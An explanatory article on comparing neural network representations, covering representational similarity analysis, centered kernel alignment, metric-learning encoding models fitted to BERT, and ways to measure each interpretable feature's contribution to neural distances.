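# Explaining the similarity between neural network representations with interpretable features

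## What a similarity score between representations leaves unexplained

An artificial neural network represents each input as lists of numbers, which place some inputs close together and others far apart. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience compare these arrangements to find out whether two networks, or a network and a brain, process the same material in similar ways. Several standard scores measure how far two arrangements agree, but they do not identify the properties of the inputs that produce the agreement. Newer methods try to identify these properties by predicting the arrangement from features that a person can name, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a photograph shows an animal.

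### Layers, activations and representations

A network processes its input in stages called layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as a chain of functions,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

in which each function is one layer and takes the output of the layer before it. A layer contains a fixed number of units (or neurons), and each unit puts out one number for a given input, its activation. Borrowing a word from psychology, researchers call a single input a stimulus. The representation of a stimulus in a layer is the vector of all the activations that the layer produces for it.

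BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every word or piece of a word, so anyone who wants one vector per sentence has to pick a position. In *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) used the vector at a special marker that BERT adds to each sentence as a summary of the whole sentence.

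"Representation" here refers only to the numbers. Some neuroscientists use the word more strictly. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, reserve it for activity that other brain regions use, which recordings alone cannot establish.

A single activation is hard to interpret, partly because the order of the units is arbitrary. A second training run could produce the same network with units 5 and 300 swapped. But as Klabunde and colleagues explain, Euclidean distances between representations stay the same if one reorders the units, rotates or reflects all the representations together, or adds the same vector to each.

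### A distance matrix from four sentences

Take four sentences and an invented layer with only two units:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The boy smiles | 0 | 0 |
| The boy smiled | 4 | 0 |
| The girl smiles | 0 | 3 |
| The girl smiled | 4 | 3 |

The neural distance between two stimuli is the Euclidean distance between their representations: subtract one vector from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. For "The boy smiles" and "The girl smiled" this gives √(4² + 3²) = 5. Doing the same for every pair fills the distance matrix:

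| | boy smiles | boy smiled | girl smiles | girl smiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **boy smiles** | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **boy smiled** | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **girl smiles** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **girl smiled** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The distance matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so four sentences yield six separate distances. In general, n stimuli yield n(n − 1)/2 distances, or 4,186 for 92 stimuli. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) mention other distance measures, such as the correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two vectors) and the Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for noise in the measurements.

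In this small case it is easy to see what the layer separates. A change of tense moves a sentence by 4 and a change of noun moves it by 3. Real matrices can have visible structure too. Nili and colleagues describe one for 92 images, measured in the human inferior temporal cortex, a region of the visual system. It has two large clusters, one for animate things and one for inanimate things, and a smaller cluster for faces within the animate one.

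These distances seem to matter to what a network does. Jalouzot and colleagues argue in the BERT paper that later layers are more likely to confuse stimuli whose representations lie close together. Distant representations can have quite different effects downstream. The distances are also fairly reproducible. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) observed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that networks trained from different random starting weights spread their representations along similar main directions, so the distances between examples are similar too.

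### Comparing two networks

A distance matrix records how similar each pair of stimuli is within one network. Subtracting one network's vectors from another's doesn't show whether the two networks are similar, because their layers may differ in size, and even when the sizes match, unit 1 in one network has no particular relation to unit 1 in the other. Neuroscientists had already faced this problem when they tried to match the units of a model to the channels of a brain scanner. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed avoiding the matching by computing a distance matrix within each system and comparing the matrices. The matrices have the same rows and columns because they cover the same stimuli.

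The idea goes back to the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, who in 1970 called it "second-order isomorphism". They argued that the pattern of relations among internal representations should correspond to the pattern among the things represented. The representation of a square need not itself be square, for example, but it should be closer to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash. The patterns of relations in two networks can be compared in the same way.

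Representational similarity analysis (RSA) carries this out as follows:

1. Present the same stimuli to both networks and record the representations in one layer of each.
2. Compute a distance matrix for each layer.
3. Write out the distances above the diagonal of both matrices, in the same order, and correlate the two lists.

Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for the last step, because there is seldom reason to expect the distances in one system to be proportional to those in another. Spearman's correlation, the usual choice, replaces each distance with its rank and then correlates the ranks. It is 1 if both networks order the pairs the same way from closest to farthest, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. To check that a score is better than chance, one can shuffle the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and count how often the shuffled matrix scores at least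 as high.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, follows the same plan but starts from the inner products between representations in place of their distances. If X and Y hold the two sets of representations, one row per stimulus and with every column centred on zero, the linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F},$$

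where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and the result lies between 0 and 1.

### Equal scores for different reasons

Now suppose three more invented networks process the four sentences. The Grammar network separates the tenses widely and the nouns hardly at all, the Word network does the reverse, and the Balanced network separates both equally. Each row of the table covers two of the six pairs:

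| The two sentences differ in | Grammar network | Word network | Balanced network |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun only | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| tense only | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| both | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

The RSA score between the Grammar network and the Balanced network is 0.87, and so is the score between the Word network and the Balanced network. The two networks resemble the Balanced network equally, but in different ways that these scores don't show. The Grammar network has the Balanced network's distinction between past and present but almost lacks its distinction between boys and girls, and the reverse is true of the Word network. The score between the Grammar and Word networks is only 0.5. Kendall's τ_A, which Nili and colleagues prefer when one of the matrices predicts many ties, doesn't separate the two comparisons with the Balanced network either, since it gives 0.53 for both.

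Even a perfect score can hide a difference of this sort. The two-unit layer from the previous example, with its gaps of 4 for tense and 3 for noun, puts the six pairs in the same order as the Grammar network does. Their RSA score is therefore exactly 1, although the noun matters a good deal in one and very little in the other. (With more stimuli and more features the ranks pin down the geometry more tightly, so this is an extreme case.)

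In real language models, nobody knows the gaps in advance. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard measures cannot show whether two models are similar because both heavily encode the same syntactic structure or because they share superficial biases about words.

RSA can partly address this. One of the two matrices can represent a hypothesis, with 0 for every pair of sentences that share a tense and 1 for every pair that differ. This matrix has a correlation of 0.87 with the matrix for the two-unit layer, so tense looks important. The corresponding matrix for the noun has a correlation of zero, which wrongly suggests that the noun has no effect. In this layer, changing the noun moves a sentence three quarters as far as changing the tense. The correlation misses this because any two of these sentences that share a noun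 differ in tense, and the difference in tense hides the effect of sharing a noun. A larger set of stimuli would weaken the problem, but features that occur together in the stimuli can always produce some version of it. Testing hypotheses one at a time does not show how much each feature contributes.

Researchers have argued for years over which differences between representations a similarity score should ignore. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) attributes this disagreement to the lack of any outside criterion for a good score.

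Checking that two networks compute the same function cannot replace such a criterion, because their distances can still disagree. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that parts of a representation irrelevant to the task can dominate an RSA comparison, making networks with the same function appear arbitrarily different. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reaches a related result for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. RSA reliably reflected a shared function only where constraints on the solution forced a unique similarity matrix. In less constrained solutions, the correlations fluctuated unpredictably even between networks that computed the same function. These results concern when to trust a score. They don't resolve the toy example, where the score is correct but doesn't explain why the representations are as similar as they are.

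### Decoding and encoding

Explaining a similarity score requires relating the representations to named features, which can be done by decoding or encoding. Decoding predicts a feature from the representation. For example, a researcher trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a sentence is in the past or present tense from its representation, then tests it on new sentences. Encoding predicts the representation from the features.

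Decoding is a good test of whether information is present, but the choice of test stimuli matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, give the example of a decoder that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. It would work on signals from the retina, because any two distinct images produce distinct patterns there. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the decoder has to succeed on animals it was not trained on.

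Even if a probe can detect a feature, that does not show that the feature organises the space, meaning that it accounts for a substantial part of the distances. The feature may merely accompany another one. If the past-tense sentences in a collection are also longer, a probe for tense may be picking up length. The feature may also have very little effect on the distances. If the tense gap in the two-unit layer shrinks from 4 to 0.01, a straight line still separates past from present without error in the absence of noise, so a probe can still score 100 percent. Yet the distance between "The boy smiles" and "The girl smiled" is then 3.00002, practically all of it due to the noun.

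Jalouzot and colleagues trained probes on BERT alongside their own method and found that the four leading features of each dataset were perfectly decodable from every layer. One of these was attachment site, which is whether a relative clause belongs to the subject of the sentence ("The woman who sees the princess admires the actress") or to its object. Although its decodability didn't change from layer to layer, its importance for predicting the neural distances rose across three orders of magnitude at layer 5. BERT is a small model by present standards and the sentences were artificial, but one clear case is enough to show that a feature can remain equally decodable while its influence on the distances changes.

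Encoding models can predict neural activity from several features at once, including nuisance features such as sentence length, and estimate what each feature contributes while accounting for the others. Conventional encoding models predict each unit separately, so they can miss information that is spread over many units. The methods that explain similarity also predict from features, but they predict the neural distance between two stimuli from the features in which the stimuli differ. For example, a metric-learning encoding model (MLEM) learns a distance over the features that matches the neural distances as closely as possible.

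A model's good predictions do not prove that its features are the right ones. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against this inference, the "feature fallacy". Many sets of features can generate the same space. If the tense and the noun in the Balanced network are each coded as 0 or 1, the sum and difference of the two codes predict every distance exactly as well as the codes themselves, but no linguist would recognise either the sum or the difference as a property of sentences.

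An explanation of similarity therefore has to predict distances between stimuli that were not used to fit it, because a model with enough adjustable weights can reproduce six distances, or six thousand, without finding anything general. It must also consider the named features together when estimating how much each contributes, or it will repeat the mistake about the noun. Those estimates then have to be tested against correlated features, features that nobody thought to include, and the possibility that the network doesn't use the distinction a feature describes.

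## Predicting distances from differences in features

Four short sentences are enough to follow the method from its simplest form to its current one. They cross two features, the number of the subject (A) and the number of the object (B): "The boy sees the girl", "The boys see the girl", "The boy sees the girls" and "The boys see the girls". Suppose that a layer places them at these distances:

| The two sentences differ in | Feature differences Δ | Squared distance | Distance |
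|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 9 | 3 |
| B only | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 10 | 3.16 |

Each row covers two of the six pairs. The task is to predict the distances from Δ, using weights that show what each feature contributes.

### One fixed matrix per hypothesis

Standard RSA has no weights to fit. To test whether the subject's number matters, we correlate the distances with a matrix of ones and zeros, as in the earlier test of tense.

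This has the same problem here as it did with tense and noun earlier, giving a Spearman correlation of 0.87 for A and zero for B. Pearson's correlation with the squared distances is even more misleading, at 0.99 for A and −0.41 for B. Changing the object from singular to plural always adds 1 to the squared distance, but the larger effect of A hides this, so the negative correlation makes it look as if the change brings sentences closer together.

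Adding the two matrices assumes that A and B matter equally. The sum predicts 1, 1 and 2 for the three rows of the table, and these predictions have a correlation of only 0.59 with the squared distances. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2021) points out that theories often don't specify how much each feature matters relative to the others. RSA therefore needs flexible models, whose parameters researchers fit to the data.

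### Regression on several matrices

The simplest flexible model gives each feature's matrix a weight and adds the results:

$$D_{ij}^2 \approx w_A\,\Delta_A + w_B\,\Delta_B$$

Least squares then finds the weights that minimize the total squared error over all pairs. In the example, w_A = 9 and w_B = 1 fit perfectly. The estimated effect of B now has the right sign and size because the regression compares pairs that differ in both features with pairs that differ in A alone.

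The formula uses squared distances because, by Pythagoras' theorem, they add up when A and B move a representation in perpendicular directions. Distances of 3 and 1 then combine to √(9 + 1) ≈ 3.16 rather than 4. The same regression on unsquared distances gives weights of 2.72 and 0.72, which underestimate the distance for every pair that differs in one feature and overestimate it for every pair that differs in both.

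Testing such a regression takes care because the distances in a matrix are not independent. A hundred stimuli yield 4,950 distances, but moving one stimulus's representation changes 99 of them. If a researcher sets aside random pairs for the test, nearly every stimulus in those pairs has also appeared in training, so the researcher has to split the stimuli rather than the pairs. With 80 stimuli for training and 20 for testing, the regression learns from 3,160 distances and predicts 190, and the 1,600 distances between the two groups go unused. Schütt and colleagues consider six stimuli the minimum for a workable experiment, since splitting them in half leaves three distances in each half.

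### Feature-reweighted RSA

Psychologists and neuroscientists wanted to know how well the layers of a vision network predict human similarity judgments or brain activity. Standard RSA counts every unit in a layer equally, so they fit a separate weight for each unit, a method called feature-reweighted RSA. The "features" are usually network units or voxels (the small volumes of tissue that a brain scanner measures), and they don't need to be interpretable.

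Kaniuth and Hebart (2021), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, start from the correlation between two representations. Once each representation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the correlation is the average product of the two activations over all p units. Reweighting puts a factor β in front of each product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k\, x_{ik}\, x_{jk}$$

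Here x_ik is the activation of unit k for stimulus i, and the same β_k applies to every pair. This is again a regression on several matrices, with one similarity matrix per unit, but it has far more weights than the example with A and B. The layers that Kaniuth and Hebart used had between 4,096 and 802,816 units, while their largest set of 118 images gave 6,903 pairs. They therefore used ridge regression, which penalizes the squared size of the weights. They chose the strength of the penalty by a second round of cross-validation within the training images, and scored the predictions on images not used in the fit.

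They tried this on seven layers from each of three vision networks, comparing each layer with human judgments for four sets of images and with two regions of the visual cortex for two of those sets. The method did significantly better than standard RSA in 119 of the 168 comparisons and significantly worse in 8, with no significant difference in the other 41. It can do worse because a weight that helps on the training images may not help on new ones.

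If we replace units with named features, the method can show which properties of the stimuli matter. But ordinary regression allows negative weights, and Kaniuth and Hebart did not constrain them in their main analyses, though they clipped predicted correlations to between −1 and 1. Negative weights can predict impossible distances. If B had a weight of −0.6, two sentences that differ only in B would have a predicted squared distance of −0.6, but the squared distance between two points in a space can't be negative.

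### The metric-learning encoding model

An MLEM avoids impossible distances by learning a function that has the form of a distance from the start. Metric learning is the branch of machine learning that fits such functions to data. For a vector Δ of feature differences, the predicted distance D satisfies

$$D^2 = \Delta^{\mathsf T} W \Delta,$$

where W is a symmetric table of weights with one row and one column per feature. With two features this expands to

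$$D^2 = w_{AA}\,\Delta_A^2 + w_{BB}\,\Delta_B^2 + 2\,w_{AB}\,\Delta_A\Delta_B.$$

The diagonal entries w_AA and w_BB are the weights of single features. The off-diagonal entry w_AB is an interaction, which only has an effect when a pair differs in both features. In the example, W is diag(9, 1), with zeros off the diagonal, so the formula reduces to the regression above.

Now suppose that the pairs differing in both features have a squared distance of 9 instead of 10. The formula then gives 9 + 1 + 2w_AB = 9, so w_AB is −0.5. In such a layer, the effects of the two features no longer add up. The distances determine the arrangement of the four points, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. In this arrangement, making the object plural moves the representation by 1 in one direction when the subject is singular, and by 1 in a perpendicular direction when the subject is plural. A diagonal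 W cannot fit these distances exactly.

The interaction w_AB must lie between −3 and 3. Two sentences that differ in both features can be at most 3 + 1 = 4 apart, the length of a detour through a sentence that differs from each in only one feature. By the same reasoning, they must be at least 3 − 1 = 2 apart. The squared distance therefore lies between 4 and 16, which gives the range for w_AB. W is positive semidefinite exactly in this range, meaning that vᵀWv is never negative for any vector v. With w_AB = −6, the squared distance would be −2. With w_AB = 5, the distance would be about 4.5, longer than the detour. Positive definiteness is slightly stricter, requiring vᵀWv to be above zero unless v is zero. It rules out a feature with zero weight, so stimuli that differ in any feature have some distance between them.

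Jalouzot and colleagues present this condition as the advantage of MLEMs over feature-reweighted RSA, because it guarantees the properties of a distance even with interactions. With three or more features the guarantee is incomplete. It would hold if Δ kept the sign of each difference, but Δ only records that two stimuli differ. Take three yes-or-no features and the positive semidefinite matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 1 & 1\\ -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

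The predicted distance is 0 between two stimuli that differ only in the first and second features, or only in the first and third, but it is 2 between two that differ only in the second and third. The path from (0, 0, 0) through (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1) therefore has length 0, although the direct distance is 2. Adding a small amount to the diagonal makes W positive definite but doesn't fix the problem. A diagonal W with no negative entries avoids it, because each feature then has its own axis, perpendicular to the others.

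With this formula, an MLEM predicts a distance of zero between stimuli that have the same values on every listed feature, even if the network separates them widely. Any two different values of a categorical feature also differ by the same amount. If the feature is the verb, "sees" differs by 1 from both "watches" and "buries".

### Two ways of fitting the weights

In the 2024 BERT paper, Jalouzot and colleagues fit W by minimising the sum, over all pairs, of the squared error in the squared distance D², plus a ridge penalty on the weights. They describe doing this for a full W with an existing algorithm that adjusts the weights freely for a few steps and then moves W to the nearest positive semidefinite matrix. In their experiments, they kept W diagonal for simplicity. The condition on W then only requires that no weight be negative, so the problem becomes a least-squares regression with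 non-negative weights. The 2025 conference version also uses a diagonal W and non-negative least squares, but scores the result on held-out sentences with Spearman's correlation.

Least squares is quick to compute and has a single best answer, which makes it easy to check. It leaves out interactions between features as long as W is diagonal. It also depends heavily on the largest distances, because it squares the predicted and true distances before comparing them. Predicting 9 for a true distance of 10 adds (100 − 81)² = 361 to the total error, while predicting 1 for a true distance of 2 adds only (4 − 1)² = 9. A few sentences that the network places far from all others can therefore largely determine the weights.

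The current version, used in the 2026 comparison of language models, maximises the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances and allows a full W. With 12 features, a full W has 78 weights instead of 12. Two technical problems make this difficult.

The first is that ranks change in jumps. Lowering the weight of A from 9 to 8 doesn't change the order of the pairs, or therefore the score, so an optimiser that works by small improvements has no information about which direction is better. Jalouzot and colleagues replace the ranks with a smooth approximation that responds to small changes. They improve the weights on one batch of pairs at a time, because a set of 7,680 sentences has more than 29 million pairs.

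The other problem is keeping W positive definite along the way. A Cholesky parameterisation solves it by writing W as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it. The optimiser changes L, and any such L produces a valid W. For the example with the interaction,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0\\ -0.167 & 0.986 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad LL^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

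Ranks are a sensible target if the absolute scale of a layer means little, and they are less sensitive to extreme distances. However, very different weights can have the same perfect score, as diag(9, 1) and diag(1.1, 1) do in the four-sentence example. Adding features can restrict the weights further. If a third feature C had a squared effect of 4, a pair differing only in A (squared distance 9) would be farther apart than a pair differing in B and C (5), so w_AA would have to exceed the sum of the other two weights. Even then, the order only limits the possible weights. This is one reason to measure a feature's importance by how much shuffling its differences worsens the predictions, as Jalouzot and colleagues do, rather than by its entry in W.

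### When two features point the same way

So far the two features have moved the representation in perpendicular directions. Suppose instead that the subject's number shifts it by (3, 0) and the object's number by (0.8, 0.6). The shifts still have lengths 3 and 1, so pairs that differ in only one feature still have squared distances of 9 and 1. But the shifts now point in similar directions, as they might if the layer had a general direction for "more than one".

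There are two ways for a pair to differ in both features:

- "The boy sees the girl" and "The boys see the girls" differ by the sum of the shifts, (3.8, 0.6), with a squared distance of 14.8.
- "The boys see the girl" and "The boy sees the girls" differ by one shift minus the other, (2.2, −0.6), with a squared distance of 5.2.

The feature differences are (1, 1) in both cases. Any model that receives only Δ must predict the same distance for both pairs, even if it includes interactions and no matter how many sentences it learns from. Least squares predicts the average, 10.

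That average is the same as in the perpendicular layer because, by the parallelogram law, the squared lengths of the sum and difference of two vectors always average to the sum of the two vectors' squared lengths. In a fully crossed set of stimuli, least squares therefore gives w_AB = 0 however closely the two shifts align. The perpendicular layer and the aligned layer both get diag(9, 1), although the RSA score between them is only 0.74. An explanation of their similarity based on these weights would miss their only difference, which is the angle between the two shifts.

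A positive interaction does not always mean that two features point the same way, because the sign can depend on which stimuli are in the set. If we remove "The boy sees the girls" from the aligned layer, the only remaining pair that differs in both features has a squared distance of 14.8, so a full W fits with w_AB = 2.4. If we instead remove "The boys see the girls" from the same layer, the only such pair has a squared distance of 5.2, which gives w_AB = −2.4.

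A diagonal W does no better with the second set of three sentences. Unconstrained regression gives weights of 7.4 for A and −0.6 for B. Non-negative least squares gives 7.1 and 0, so the object's number appears to have no effect, even though changing it always moves the representation by 1.

Fitting ranks by maximising the exact Spearman correlation would produce an interaction in the aligned layer, even though the effects of the two features add up there. Across all six pairs of this layer, the predictions 9, 1 and 10 have a correlation of 0.74 with the true distances. The correlation rises to 0.85 if the pairs that differ in both features tie with the pairs that differ only in A, which requires w_AB = −0.5.

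Keeping the signs of the differences fixes this. If singular is 0 and plural is 1, the signed differences are (1, 1) for the first pair and (1, −1) for the second. With 9 and 1 on the diagonal and 2.4 off it, the same formula gives exactly 14.8 and 5.2. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two shifts, which is positive when they point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. A category with many values, such as the verb, needs a separate yes-or-no feature for each value, so the number of weights grows quickly. Jalouzot and colleagues use unsigned differences for categories and absolute differences for quantities such as word frequency, so their off-diagonal weights are not evidence that two features share a direction.

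### What flexible fitting costs

Each step after the fixed matrix has added freedom to fit the data, which also increases the risk of fitting noise. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) suggests a penalty for extra parameters in addition to tests on separate data. Researchers disagree about whether such precautions are enough for choosing between rival models.

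Kaniuth and Hebart support reweighting with a simulation. They generated a target from a known set of features and compared two candidates. The better one contained all the relevant features and many irrelevant ones, while the worse one contained some of the relevant features and no irrelevant ones. Standard RSA ranked the worse candidate higher. Reweighting reduced the influence of the irrelevant features and reversed the ranking.

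The rival models in this simulation differ a lot, but Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, compared models that were harder to tell apart. They simulated the responses of 121 voxels to ten active features, then built a rival model by replacing one of the ten with a feature that had the same correlations with the other nine. Fitting weights improved both models' predictions on held-out stimuli but didn't consistently make it easier to choose the right model. That makes sense, since the rival still had nine of the ten active features and could benefit just as much from fitted weights.

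The most extensive test is by Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*. They used a public collection of human judgments in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. To predict these choices from a vision network, researchers commonly multiply its representations by a fitted matrix M and take the pair with the largest inner product as the most similar. Written in terms of distances, this is the MLEM formula with W = MMᵀ and signed differences between activations in place of feature differences. Avitan and Golan asked whether the procedure can identify the right network when the answer is known:

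1. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to about 4.5 million human judgments of 1,854 images.
2. They made one fitted network the source of simulated judgments, with enough randomness to match the inconsistency of real people. (The majority choice of the other participants predicts a person's choice 67.8 percent of the time.)
3. They refitted all 20 networks from scratch to the simulated judgments and tested them on new images.
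4. They counted a success if the source network made the best predictions.

They repeated this 600 times for each amount of training data. Guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time. The success rate was below 20 percent with a few thousand judgments, below 50 percent with 100,000, and below 80 percent with 4.2 million. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions gave no improvement, so unequal numbers of weights don't explain the failures. With ten more networks in the comparison, the rate levelled off near 70 percent.

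The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly scored highest on data that another network had generated. Networks whose distances had changed most during the original fit to human judgments were especially hard to identify as the source. Less flexible fits made the source easier to identify but predicted real human judgments less well. All the scores came from new images, so testing on held-out data doesn't remove the problem.

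This may count less against MLEMs, which usually serve a different purpose. In the usual MLEM study, the researcher knows which network produced the distances and wants to know how much each named feature contributes. An MLEM also has far fewer weights, 12 or 78 for a dozen features, compared with 250,000 in the reduced fits of Avitan and Golan. And the activations of an artificial network contain no measurement noise, unlike human choices. Avitan and Golan limit their numbers to this task and this set of networks, and say that one cannot infer from them how severe the problem is for neural data.

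The objection does apply when someone uses an MLEM to argue for one set of features over another. Suppose a rival description of the four sentences lists their length in letters instead of the number of the object. Length is correlated with number because a plural object adds an "s", so a weight fitted to length can account for much of the effect of number. A good score on new sentences would then support both descriptions. Having few weights makes this less likely to happen by chance, but it doesn't help if the features are correlated.

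A researcher can find out in advance how serious this is for a given set of stimuli. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) simulates distances from each layer of each candidate model, and counts how often the model that generated them is correctly identified as the noise increases. Repeating this for several sets of stimuli shows which sets distinguish the models. Avitan and Golan also recommend constraining the fit more tightly and using stimuli on which the candidates disagree. In the present example, these would be sentences in which number and length vary separately, such as ones with irregular plurals.

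However, such a simulation has to start from representations. If it instead generates distances from ΔᵀWΔ with unsigned differences, all pairs that differ in the same features have the same distance before noise is added. The two pairs at 14.8 and 5.2 could then never occur, and the MLEM would pass without being tested on its weak point.

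## Measuring how much each feature contributes

Once a model predicts the neural distances, there are several ways to state how much each feature contributed, and they can give very different numbers for the same layer. Researchers mainly use four:

| Measure | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Fitted weight | How much the predicted squared distance grows when two stimuli differ in this feature and no other |
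| Plain shuffling | How much accuracy the fitted model loses when the feature's values no longer match the stimuli |
| Conditional shuffling | How much accuracy it loses when one shuffles only the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict |
| Variance partitioning | How much more of the variation in the distances a model explains with the feature than without it |

### Weights and plain shuffling

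Take the layer in which changing the subject's number adds 9 to the squared distance and changing the object's number adds 1. Suppose a large set of sentences contains the four combinations of singular and plural equally often, and sentences with the same combination have the same representation. A quarter of the pairs of sentences then have a squared distance of 0, a quarter 1, a quarter 9 and a quarter 10. An MLEM with a weight of 9 for the subject's number and 1 for the object's number predicts all of these distances exactly.

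Plain shuffling works as follows:

1. Fit the model to one set of sentences and score its predictions on another.
2. Shuffle the feature's values among the test sentences, so that a sentence with a plural subject may now count as singular, and recompute the feature differences.
3. Score the predictions again without refitting the model.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the drop in the score.

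In the example, shuffling the subject's number lowers the Spearman correlation from 1 to 0.2, and shuffling the object's number lowers it to 0.8. The importances are therefore 0.8 and 0.2.

Jalouzot and colleagues use this definition in their 2026 comparison of language models, where they also shuffle interactions between features. They prefer it to the raw weights, which depend more on a feature's scale and its correlations with other features. For example, counting a word's frequency per million words instead of per thousand multiplies the differences by 1,000 and divides the fitted weight by a million, but doesn't change the importance.

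A drop in Spearman correlation is also easier to compare across networks because it is on the same scale in each one. But a drop of 0.15 is three quarters of the accuracy in a layer where the model scores 0.2, and only a quarter where it scores 0.6. When Jalouzot and colleagues compared single units of BERT in 2024, they divided each unit's feature importances by the share of variation that its model explained.

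The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the pairs, so the importances would still be 0.8 and 0.2 if the squared gaps were 1.1 and 1. The importances show that the subject matters more, but not by how much.

### Conditional shuffling

Plain shuffling can assign importance to a feature that contributes nothing if it is correlated with a feature that does contribute. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) derives the size of this error for linear regression.

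Suppose a quantity depends only on the number of words in a sentence, but the model also receives the number of letters. Both features have a standard deviation of one, and their correlation is 0.8. With limited training data, the regression might give the word count a weight of 0.9 and the letter count 0.1, when the correct weights are 1 and 0. Because the features are correlated, the letter count mostly makes up for the low weight on the word count, and the mean squared error is only 0.004. Shuffling the letter counts across sentences breaks this correlation and raises the error to 0.020, so the letter count appears to matter. Testing on more sentences doesn't help, because it doesn't correct the weights.

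The remedy is to shuffle only what the other features cannot predict. A second model, such as a random forest (an average of many decision trees), predicts feature j from all the others. Call its prediction x̂_j. The shuffled version of the feature is then

$$\tilde{x}_j = \hat{x}_j + (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^{\text{shuffled}}.$$

If ten-word sentences have 45 letters on average, a ten-word sentence with 48 letters has a remainder of 3. After the shuffle, it might receive a remainder of −2 from another sentence and count as having 43 letters, which is plausible for ten words. In the regression above, the error after conditional shuffling is still 0.004, so the importance of the letter count is exactly zero.

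Adding remainders can give a yes-or-no feature a fractional value. Chamma and colleagues therefore offer another version, which draws the new value from stimuli that the random forest sorts into the same group.

They also prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently well-behaved model, the conditional importance of a feature that adds nothing goes to zero. Dividing the importance by its standard deviation gives a p-value. In their benchmarks, conditional shuffling with a deep neural network as the predictor consistently reached top accuracy.

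### Variance partitioning

Variance partitioning compares models fitted with different sets of features. The score is R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains. Suppose that feature A alone explains 0.30 of the variation in the squared distances, B alone explains 0.25, and a model with both explains 0.40. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{unique to A} &= R^2_{A,B} - R^2_B = 0.40 - 0.25 = 0.15\\
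\text{unique to B} &= R^2_{A,B} - R^2_A = 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10\\
\text{shared} &= R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B} = 0.30 + 0.25 - 0.40 = 0.15.
\end{aligned}$$

The three parts add up to 0.40, and neither feature explains the remaining 0.60. Adding the scores of the two separate models would give 0.55, because the sum counts the shared part twice.

The shared part can be negative. If A alone explained 0.20, B alone 0.05 and both together 0.40, the shared part would be 0.20 + 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.15. This happens when two features together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone, for instance because one hides the effect of the other.

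In the layer with weights of 9 and 1, the subject's unique share is 0.988 and the object's is 0.012. The ratio is 81 to 1 because variance grows with the square of the weight. In this layer, the subject's number therefore matters 81 times as much as the object's by explained variance, but 9 times as much by the weights, 4 times by the drop in Spearman correlation and 3 times by distance. All four figures are correct, so saying that a feature "dominates" a layer means little unless the measure is given.

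A unique share and a conditional importance both measure what a feature adds to the others. In linear regression with plenty of data, conditional shuffling lowers R² by exactly twice the unique share if the other features predict this one linearly. The drop is doubled because shuffling removes the part of the feature that the others don't predict and also replaces it with a wrong value. A's unique share of 0.15 would then correspond to a drop of 0.30.

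Conditional shuffling usually takes less computation than refitting, because the main model needs to be fitted only once. Finding the unique shares of 12 features by refitting takes 13 models, and finding every overlap among them takes 4,095. Researchers who want the overlaps therefore tend to group their features into a few families.

*Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2025) measures each feature's contribution in order to find out why the representations of speech models predict human brain activity so well. The data came from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients, recorded while they listened to half an hour of a podcast. The quantity being predicted was the activity at each electrode rather than a distance, but the arithmetic is the same.

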